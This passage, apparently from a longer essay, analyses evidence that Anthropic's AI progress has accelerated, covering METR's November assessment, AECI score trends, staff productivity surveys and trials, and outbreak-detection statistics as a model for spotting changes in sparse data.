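METR's assessment of 5 November is the most detailed outside examination of a company's pace of progress so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and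 a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The evaluators had records and interviews but didn't test the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could refuse requests, and midway through the evaluation it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably gaining capability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI trend, whose slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope.

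| Analysis of AECI | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes a constant pace, but it accounts only for errors in the models' scores, not for uncertainty about which models belong in the fit or how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions about difficulty, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. More models would narrow the interval but would not solve the problem of unequal units, because they would not show which scale is right.

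METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. AECI may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration is not real. In either case, the main estimate depends on which developers' models help to set the scale.

METR also listed reasons its overall judgement could be wrong. The true acceleration could be higher if AI is closer to automating research than it appears, or lower if factors other than AI contributed more or Anthropic had been unusually slow before October 2025. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and success on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to open-ended work.

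Published scores show why a slow baseline is a concern. Anthropic fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points, and Mythos 5.1 reached 162 in September 2026. That is an average of 14.5 points a year, slightly more than the older trend of 13.6. If the pace rose 1.9-fold in October 2025, it must have been about 11 points a year before and 20 after to fit these two scores. Against a baseline of 13.6, the same 20 points a year would be a 1.5-fold increase. METR's own series also included unreleased models, so this calculation only illustrates how much a few points in the old slope can matter.

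METR published about thirteen months after the break, close to what the earlier scaling law would predict. The worked example assumed 15 points of progress a year and noise of 2.5 points, and AECI's intervals, taken at face value, imply similar standard errors of 2.3 to 2.8 points. With six releases a year and an unknown break date, a doubling of the pace should take about ten and a half months to detect, or sixteen to seventeen with correlated errors and a two-year baseline. The investigation took eleven weeks, in which a company moving at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in twenty-two.

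Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The public can therefore read the part of the case that rests on the 1.9 figure, which may not be the strongest part.

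### What the unreleased models changed

Anthropic's conclusion in September was reasonable given only the released models. Mowshowitz, who had always doubted it, grants that the public scores alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

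A single jump in scores can look like a change of slope for a long time. Suppose Mythos Preview, which appeared halfway through the year from October 2025 to October 2026, was six months ahead of an otherwise steady trend. A line fitted to that whole year would show an acceleration factor of about 1.6 if it had to start on the old trend, and about 1.75 if it did not. Most of the acceleration in METR's factor of 1.9 could therefore come from one jump. Only models from the end of the period can show whether scores kept pulling away from the old trend, and in the autumn of 2026 many of those models were still inside the company.

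Some models will stay inside AI companies. Anthropic's August report discussed two systems, called Model 1 and Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Another, Model 3 Early, was a version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) recorded its observations of that model on 23 September, and Anthropic released it on 9 November, so an outside evaluator who had to wait for the release would have been almost seven weeks behind METR. METR saw the model as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

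METR also dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, not by when customers could. This avoids the distortion that arises in public charts when the delay between the two changes. Suppose the delay grows from one month to three over a year. Two models released twelve months apart would then have become available internally only ten months apart. The public trend would look a sixth slower than the real one, enough to hide a 1.2-fold acceleration completely. If safety testing takes longer as models become more dangerous, public release dates will make an acceleration look smaller at the time when detecting it matters most.

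### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against the idea that Anthropic simply began training larger models. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

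The mix of causes seems to have changed during the year. The detection methods above can find the date when a trend steepened, but knowing that date may not explain why the trend stayed steep. Hiring may have started the acceleration in October 2025, and AI may have sustained it a year later. An evaluator who looked only for causes around October 2025 could easily miss AI's contribution.

METR mostly describes AI helping people. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers reported "signs of life". One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

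If computing power grew at its usual rate and software had supplied half of earlier progress, a 1.9-fold overall speed-up means software progress ran 2.8 times as fast as before. That is close to the threefold speed-up that Forethought treats as dangerous. But the baselines differ, and some of the gain came from people.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, read METR's results as showing that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found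 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which would mean that the August report missed the crossing.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, published four days after METR's assessment, still did not treat the threshold as met. Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate of 1.9. Zinner reported that Anthropic had declared the threshold met by the end of November, but based on expected progress.

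METR's estimate doesn't settle the question. If the logarithm of the factor is normally distributed, METR's interval implies about a 40% chance that the factor exceeds 2, before accounting for the choice of scale. The policy also sets two comparisons, both harder to pass than a doubling of the average earlier pace.

One way to measure AI's effect is to compare the actual pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Let *A* be the acceleration factor and *q* the share of the acceleration that AI caused. Without AI, the pace would have been 1 + (1 − q)(A − 1) times the old pace. If *A* is 1.9 and *q* is 80%, that is 1.18, so AI made progress 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. For AI to have doubled the pace with the same *q*, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one. AI's effect would be larger if progress would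 otherwise have slowed, as it might when easy discoveries run out.

The other comparison is with the fastest pace over at least three model generations before AI made a significant contribution. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 points between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 15 points a year. If they count as three generations, Anthropic would need 30 points a year, while 1.9 times the older trend of 13.6 is 26 points a year. But the policy also counts expected progress, and a company that sees its pace rising may expect to pass 30 soon.

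Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a true fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely. It took the claim to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

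Kwa (2026) inferred in July from the eightfold rise in code per engineer that coding agents alone made researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, assuming that a line of code was still worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed. In the simple model used earlier, a twofold uplift in productivity raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.2, and a fourfold uplift by 1.5. Kwa's minimum is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's forecast, and even the staff's estimate implies less than a doubling of the overall pace. AI alone would need to provide an almost eightfold uplift to reach METR's 1.9.

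### Task success and training loss

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

A doubled success rate doesn't mean that progress doubled its pace. With only two readings, one can calculate a slope but not a change of slope. Percentages also bend by themselves. Suppose ability grows steadily, so that the logarithm of the odds of success rises by the same amount every seven months. A series that passes through 23% and 46% would then run

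9%, 23%, 46%, 71%, 87%

The gains are 14, 23, 25 and 16 percentage points. On a chart, this steady progress would look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown. OpenAI could avoid this by plotting log-odds, but the choice of tasks would still be a problem. As researchers come to trust their agents, they may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with every model would separate the two effects until the models saturated it.

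Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a much smoother series. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve since GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

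The noise is so low that a change in the pace of pretraining should be visible after a few models. But a company can also move the curve by changing its training recipe or the format of the test text, and the curve does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, shows loss alongside AECI for several OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
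|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, yet its AECI score is 12 points below o3's. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss hardly changed while AECI rose by 22 points, more than nineteen months of progress at Anthropic's older pace. At Anthropic, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but AECI rose by 10 points across them. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and the gains from that shift would not appear on the curve.

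## What small staff surveys and productivity experiments can show

A staff survey takes a few days and can begin as soon as people have used a new model. By comparison, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic before estimating that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic has surveyed its staff since 2025, and the uplift they report from AI has risen steeply. But METR's experiments with software developers suggest that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

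### From two times to four times

In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, whom it recruited through internal channels and direct outreach. Respondents to the *Claude at Work Survey* chose from bands, such as 20–40% or 40–60% more work done in the same time, so someone whose gain grew from 42% to 58% would have given the same answer both times. Later surveys collected numerical estimates.

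| Model | Date | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Staff from among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median and geometric mean about 4 |

The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. For Opus 4.6, lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes productivity gains of 30% to 700% from the system card, with a median of 100%. Anthropic published the geometric mean for Mythos Preview in that model's system card. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the answers, so a few enormous ones affect it less.)

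In the March poll, staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than staff estimated.

An uplift of 4 could mean several things, according to Redwood Research. It could mean that everyone works four times as fast, which Redwood considered very unlikely. It could mean that the company is as productive as if it had four times as many employees, which is a much smaller gain because extra people can't always divide up the work. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which could be true even if many of those tasks were unimportant. Redwood's rough guess was that the uplift was equivalent to everyone working 1.55 times as fast, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put this figure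 closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The wording of a survey question can change the answer as much as a new model does. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside AI companies, between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3 times when METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, but between 1.4 and 2 times when it asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become. Answers from the same people in the same survey therefore differed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1, which is similar to the doubling in Anthropic's reported uplift between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

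Estimates of how much uplift it would take to double the pace of AI progress also differ widely. Anthropic estimated about 40, roughly ten times what its staff reported, and Redwood estimated 5.3. In Redwood's model, software supplies two thirds of all progress, and software progress speeds up by the uplift raised to the power 0.55. Redwood considers powers from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range the required uplift falls from 21 to 3.7. With the same two-thirds share, Anthropic's figure implies a power of about 0.25. A survey can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about how much research depends on labour and how much on computing power.

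### What sixteen or eighteen answers can rule out

Anthropic also used a staff survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on the 16-person survey because the model had already passed most of the automated tests. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

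Even if everyone in a survey of 16 or 18 research staff answers no, one in seven of their colleagues might answer yes. If a share *p* of the staff would answer yes, the probability that *n* people chosen at random all answer no is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability stays above 5% until *p* reaches 17% for 16 people, or 15% for 18. These limits apply only to how many staff would answer yes, and the staff may all be mistaken about the model.

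According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Excluding that person makes the result zero of 15 and raises the upper limit to 18%. Counting the answer as a yes raises the limit to 26%.

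METR had several other criticisms:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance had to give the same answer.
- The questionnaire told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged cautious answers.
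- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, who might then have felt pressure to lower them. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think the pressure was strong.
- METR doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

METR considered the small sample a minor issue, but it considered the coarse answers and the doubtful accuracy of self-reports significant. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

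In April, Anthropic published a similar survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its tools. Based on the one in 18, a 90% interval for the share of all staff who think it already could runs from 0.3% to 24%.

Four of 18 looks like a rise from zero of 16 in February. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of this split if the model made no difference. If four yes answers fall at random among 34 people, there is a 6.6% chance that all four land in the group of 18, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

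But the comparison between February and April is unfair, because Anthropic questioned the high answers only in February. In the raw answers, the share did not rise. It was five of 16 (31%) in February, before the follow-ups, and four of 18 (22%) in April, or five of 18 (28%) if the person who thought Mythos Preview already qualified was not one of the four.

A company can create a false trend by following up on survey answers in one wave but not the next. Suppose 20 of 100 staff would say yes after careful thought, but one person in ten misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The raw count is 26, made up of 18 correct yeses and 8 mistaken ones. If the company follows up only with those who said yes, it removes the 8 mistakes but misses the two people who said no by mistake, so it reports 18%. If it then skips the follow-up in the next wave, the share rises to 26% although nobody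 has changed their mind.

Larger samples would at least make the results depend less on luck. A company needs about fifty respondents in each survey wave to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%.

### Errors that respondents share

Chance is a poor explanation for the rise in reported uplift from 2 to 4. Uplift is a ratio, so it is easier to analyse as a logarithm. Let *s* be the standard deviation of individual answers on that scale, *n* the number of respondents, and τ the standard deviation of the shared error, which moves every answer in a wave in the same direction. Then

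variance of the wave's mean = s²/n + τ²

The mean, median and range of the Opus 4.6 answers suggest that *s* was between 0.5 and 0.7. The table uses 0.7 and gives the typical error in a wave's average uplift.

| Shared error | 16 respondents | 130 respondents | Unlimited respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 22% | 12% | 11% |
| τ = 0.3 | 41% | 36% | 35% |

Without shared error, the difference between the two waves has a standard error of 0.19. A doubling is 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, or 3.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a rise that large about once in 10,000 pairs of surveys. But if shared error typically moves each wave's result by 30% (τ = 0.27), a doubling is only just significant at the 5% level. If the shared error is slightly larger, the doubling isn't significant, and surveying thousands more people would hardly help.

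An acceleration in uplift is even harder to detect than a rise. It takes at least three waves, because the evaluator has to compare growth between the last two waves with growth between the first two. The logarithm of the ratio of these growth factors is y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, where each *y* is the logarithm of a wave's average. If the shared errors are independent between waves, they give this quantity a variance of 6τ². With τ at 0.27 and no sampling error, the second growth factor has to be five times the first for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For example, if reported uplift doubled between the first two waves, it would have to grow tenfold between the second and third.

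### Perceived and measured speed

To find out how large shared errors can be, researchers need to measure the same people's speed independently. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks from their own projects before starting them, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

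METR describes the gap as 40 percentage points. If tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI and developers thought they took 0.8 times as long, they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.8, or about 1.5. This error is larger than the 30% that would make the rise from 2 to 4 doubtful, but it would have cancelled out if it had been equally large in both waves.

METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both 95% intervals include zero, running from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the newcomers.

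METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. A growing number of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

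This kind of selection can hide an acceleration completely. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the rest, for a true average of 35%. If the developer keeps two fifths of the high-saving tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure an average saving of 29%. A better model then saves 80% on the high-saving tasks, which raises the true average to 45%. The developer now dreads doing those tasks by hand and keeps four fifths of them out. The measured saving falls to 22% even though the true saving has risen.

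For the returning developers, the change between the trials is clearer than the later result alone. Tasks with AI went from taking 1.19 times as long as tasks without it to 0.82 times as long, an improvement by a factor of 1.45. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the change is about 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant. However, the first estimate includes six developers who didn't take part again, and those who returned were willing to work without AI for a third of the earlier pay.

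Both trials are now out of date as measures of AI tools. The first used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even the later one began sixteen months before December 2026. They are still useful evidence of how far perceptions can be from measured speed.

### Whether a steady bias would cancel

The AI Futures Project argues that the trend in Anthropic's surveys is informative even if staff exaggerate, because exaggeration can't explain the trend unless it was itself growing significantly. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the reported gain (uplift minus one) grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual capability trend, and after adjusting for that, the group estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months.

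The argument works only for certain kinds of bias. If staff always overstate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is correct. But if they overstate their speed by a constant factor of 1.5, as METR's developers did, a reported uplift of 1.25 means that AI was slowing them down, so there was no initial gain to double. The ratio between the two waves, 3.2, would still be correct, so a company should rely on the ratio rather than on the growth of the gain.

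There is also good reason to expect the bias to change, partly because people with better agents do work they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people used AI to build a tool that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check.

Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that would have taken 45 hours without AI. In the other 10 hours, the researcher makes dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand but are worth only as much as five hours of important work done without AI. The week's tasks would have taken 145 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.6. But the value of the week's output has risen only from 40 hours of unaided important work to 50, a factor of 1.25. If a new model then doubles the number of dashboards, the reported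 speed-up will rise to 6.1, but the value will rise only to 1.4 times its level without AI.

A survey's timing can also affect its bias. Anthropic gave staff access to Mythos Preview on 24 February and polled them in March, when they had used it for a few weeks at most. At that stage, people may think of the tasks the model has just made easy and not yet notice what slows them down instead. Anthropic followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind.

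The respondents also changed from wave to wave. METR found that people who used AI more reported larger gains, so surveying the heaviest users probably raised the Sonnet 4.5 figure. The true rise since then could be larger than the reported one. But Todd suspected that the Mythos Preview poll also attracted the most active users, which would have raised its figure too. Knowing that people's estimates of their own speed are unreliable can also change their answers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

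If Redwood's guess of 1.55 is right, Anthropic's staff overstated their uplift by a factor of 2.6 in March 2026, compared with 1.5 for METR's developers a year earlier. The two groups are too different to treat this as a measured trend. But if the bias within one company grew that much, reported uplift would rise by a factor of 1.7 even if true uplift did not change.

Code output provides a partial check on the surveys. According to Kwa, Anthropic's staff each produced 2.5 times as much code as before AI in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then in a simple economic model uplift is the square root of these figures, or 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. Uplift would have risen by a factor of 1.5 between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, roughly when Mythos Preview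 became available inside the company alongside Opus 4.6, compared with the doubling in the surveys.

The level of uplift is less certain than the change, because AI may write longer code for the same job. If the extra length stays constant, it doesn't affect the ratio between quarters. In METR's first trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for this reduces the final eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI helps less with important code, then gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. It would be easier to tell real gains from growing optimism if a company published both series in the same months.

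### Surveys and experiments that could detect a change

A company can remove part of the error by asking the same people in every wave. Some people always give high answers and others always give low ones, and these differences cancel when each person's new answer is compared with their last. If the correlation between a person's answers in two waves is ρ, the variance of the average change due to individual answers is

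2s² × (1 − ρ)/n

With *s* at 0.7 and ρ at 0.8, a panel of 18 people estimates the change as precisely as two new samples of 90 people each. If there is no shared error, the smallest rise in uplift that the panel could detect with 80% power is a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.8 for two new samples of 18. The company would have to report separately on people who join or leave, because the panel's average would rise if sceptics left.

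Anchored questions, which ask every wave about the same reference point using the same definition of uplift, help with the shared error that remains. METR's respondents estimated the value of AI to their work at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again. If respondents then put March 2026 at 3 instead of 2, their judgement of the same month will have shifted by a factor of 1.5, and part of any rise in their current estimates will probably come from that shift. Correcting for the shift would be imperfect because memory fades.

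METR recommends larger samples and also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity. Redwood would rather survey employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not representative. The variance formula favors Redwood's approach if careful respondents share less error. Ten people with a shared error (τ) of 0.1 give a typical error of about 27%, compared with 36% for 130 people with a τ of 0.3.

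Evaluators should hold follow-up interviews with a random sample of respondents, including people who gave low answers. METR reviewed seven people in its survey who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value of their work. Without a similar review of low answers, an evaluator can't tell whether the people who gave them understated the value of their work.

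Experiments can measure the remaining bias directly. In each wave, a company could randomly assign a few tasks to be done without AI and compare the measured uplift with what staff report. METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out or hold tasks back. It also considered giving everyone the same tasks, so that people can't choose which ones to submit. Assigning each person to do all their tasks either with or without AI would reduce the withholding of tasks, but would discourage more people from joining and make the estimates less precise.

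To get an early warning, a company could instead randomly assign tasks to its newest model or the previous one. Staff would probably object to this less than to working without AI, and the experiment would directly measure the change between waves. Staff would still have to submit tasks before knowing which model they would get.

Companies can also estimate time savings from records of completed work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold per person. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper bound on true uplift, since people choose tasks that suit the agent. A company that saves its transcripts could have the same AI model score old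 and new sessions together, so that a change of judge isn't mistaken for a change in uplift.

If these measures cut the shared error from 0.3 to 0.1 in a panel of 18 people, the smallest rise between two waves that the company could detect with 80% power would be a factor of about 1.55, compared with 3.3 when each wave has new respondents. In the simple model used earlier, a rise of 1.55 would speed up overall AI progress by only about 12%. A capability index would take years to reveal a change that small, if it ever did. A well-designed survey could therefore detect growing uplift well before capability scores depart from their trend.

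## What disease surveillance teaches about sparse and delayed data

Companies survey their staff because the answers arrive before capability scores do. Public health agencies have faced a similar problem for decades. They want to detect an outbreak while it is small, when a rare infection may cause only three or four cases a week, some laboratories haven't reported yet, and earlier outbreaks distort the baseline. Unlike AI companies, they have been able to test their alarms on many outbreaks.

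### A baseline from the same weeks of past years

Epidemiologists in England and Wales have screened weekly laboratory reports by computer since the early 1990s. *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) described the method, which became the usual choice at European health institutes. One reason, according to *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014), is that the institutes don't have to tune it for each disease.

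The algorithm first predicts this week's count. For week 20, it takes weeks 17 to 23 of each of the previous five years, or 35 counts in all, so that it compares spring with spring. It then fits a regression to them:

log μ = α + β × t, with variance φ × μ

Here μ is the expected count and φ measures overdispersion. If cases occurred independently, counts would follow a Poisson distribution and φ would be 1. Infections come in clusters, so φ is often larger. The original version includes the trend β only if it is statistically significant, the data cover at least three years, and the prediction stays below the highest past count.

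Next, the algorithm reduces the influence of past outbreaks by giving unusually high counts less weight and fitting the regression again. Suppose 32 of the 35 baseline weeks had about two cases each, but an old outbreak caused 15 cases a week in the other three. Without this step, the outbreak would raise both the expected count and the estimated φ, and the agency would need more than 20 cases, instead of seven, to raise an alarm.

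Finally, it calculates an upper limit for the current week. In its simplest form this is

U = μ + z × √(φμ + v)

where *v* is the variance of the estimate of μ and *z* sets the false-alarm rate. (The algorithm usually does this on a transformed scale, because small counts are skewed.) Epidemiologists rank infections by how far the count has risen towards or beyond the limit, (count − μ)/(U − μ), and look into those that score 1 or more. The English system ignores infections with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks.

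In 2013 Angela Noufaily and colleagues, including Farrington, revised the method because it raised too many false alarms. The original reduced the weight of any count more than about one standard deviation above expectation. Around one ordinary week in six is that high, so the algorithm treated normal variation as outbreaks and set its limits too low. The revision raised the cut-off to 2.58 standard deviations. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* explains that the revised method also uses all the weeks of the past five years, with a ten-level seasonal factor, and almost always fits a trend.

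The revision leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline so that an outbreak already under way doesn't raise the level it is compared against. It also takes its limit from a negative binomial distribution, which allows for overdispersion, but the usual calculation omits *v*, the uncertainty of the baseline. This omission matters little for a health agency with more than 200 baseline weeks, but it matters a great deal for an AI company with only eight.

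### An alarm at two expected cases a week

Suppose the regression predicts two cases of a rare salmonella type this week. The table gives the probability of various counts when there is no outbreak.

| Cases this week | Probability of at least this many, φ = 1 | Probability of at least this many, φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 7 | 0.45% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 0.11% | 2.0% |
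| 11 | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

The English system usually allows a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each week. With φ at 1, it should raise an alarm at seven cases, which gives one false alarm in about 221 weeks, or just over four years. A bell curve with the same mean and variance would put the limit at 5.6, so six cases would trigger an alarm and false alarms would come every 14 months.

Overdispersion matters even more. If φ is actually 2, a threshold of seven cases will produce a false alarm every 28 weeks on average, and the agency would have to raise the threshold to 11 cases to get the false-alarm rate it wanted.

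If an outbreak doubles the average to four cases a week, the chance of seven or more cases in a given week is only 11% with φ at 1, so the alarm takes nine weeks on average. If it quadruples the average to eight, the alarm takes about a week and a half.

A CUSUM that subtracts 3 from each week's count and raises an alarm when the running total reaches 5 detects the smaller outbreak sooner. Counts of 4, 5 and 5 give totals of 1, 3 and 5, so the alarm comes in the third week even though no count reached seven. On average, this chart detects the doubling in 5.2 weeks instead of nine and gives a false alarm every 188 weeks, but it has no advantage for the quadrupling.

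### Seven days of history

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) needs almost no historical data. Its C1 method calculates the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days' counts and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. C2 does the same but ends the seven-day window two days earlier, to keep the start of an outbreak out of the baseline. C3 adds up the amounts by which the last three days' C2 scores (the number of standard deviations above the mean) exceed 1, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 2.

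The outbreak-detection rule C1 raises an alarm when a count exceeds the baseline mean by three standard deviations, but it estimates the mean and standard deviation from just seven counts. If both were known exactly, data that follow a bell curve would exceed the limit only 0.13% of the time. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculated that the true false-alarm rate is 1.55%, twelve times the nominal one, even if the data follow a bell curve perfectly. In an example with a mean of 7.1 meningitis cases a month, C1 set the limit at 15.0, while a limit that allowed for the short baseline was 20.8. When they divided the seven baseline counts by four, C1's false-alarm rate rose to 9.5%. An AI evaluator who estimates normal progress from seven releases and applies a three-standard-deviation rule would underestimate the false-alarm rate in the same way.

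A short baseline also adapts too quickly. Salmon and colleagues applied C1 to weekly German salmonella counts from 2011, when contaminated sprouts caused an outbreak. C1 detected the outbreak, but the high counts then entered the baseline and raised the limit so much that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak immediately afterwards.

### How often the alarms are right

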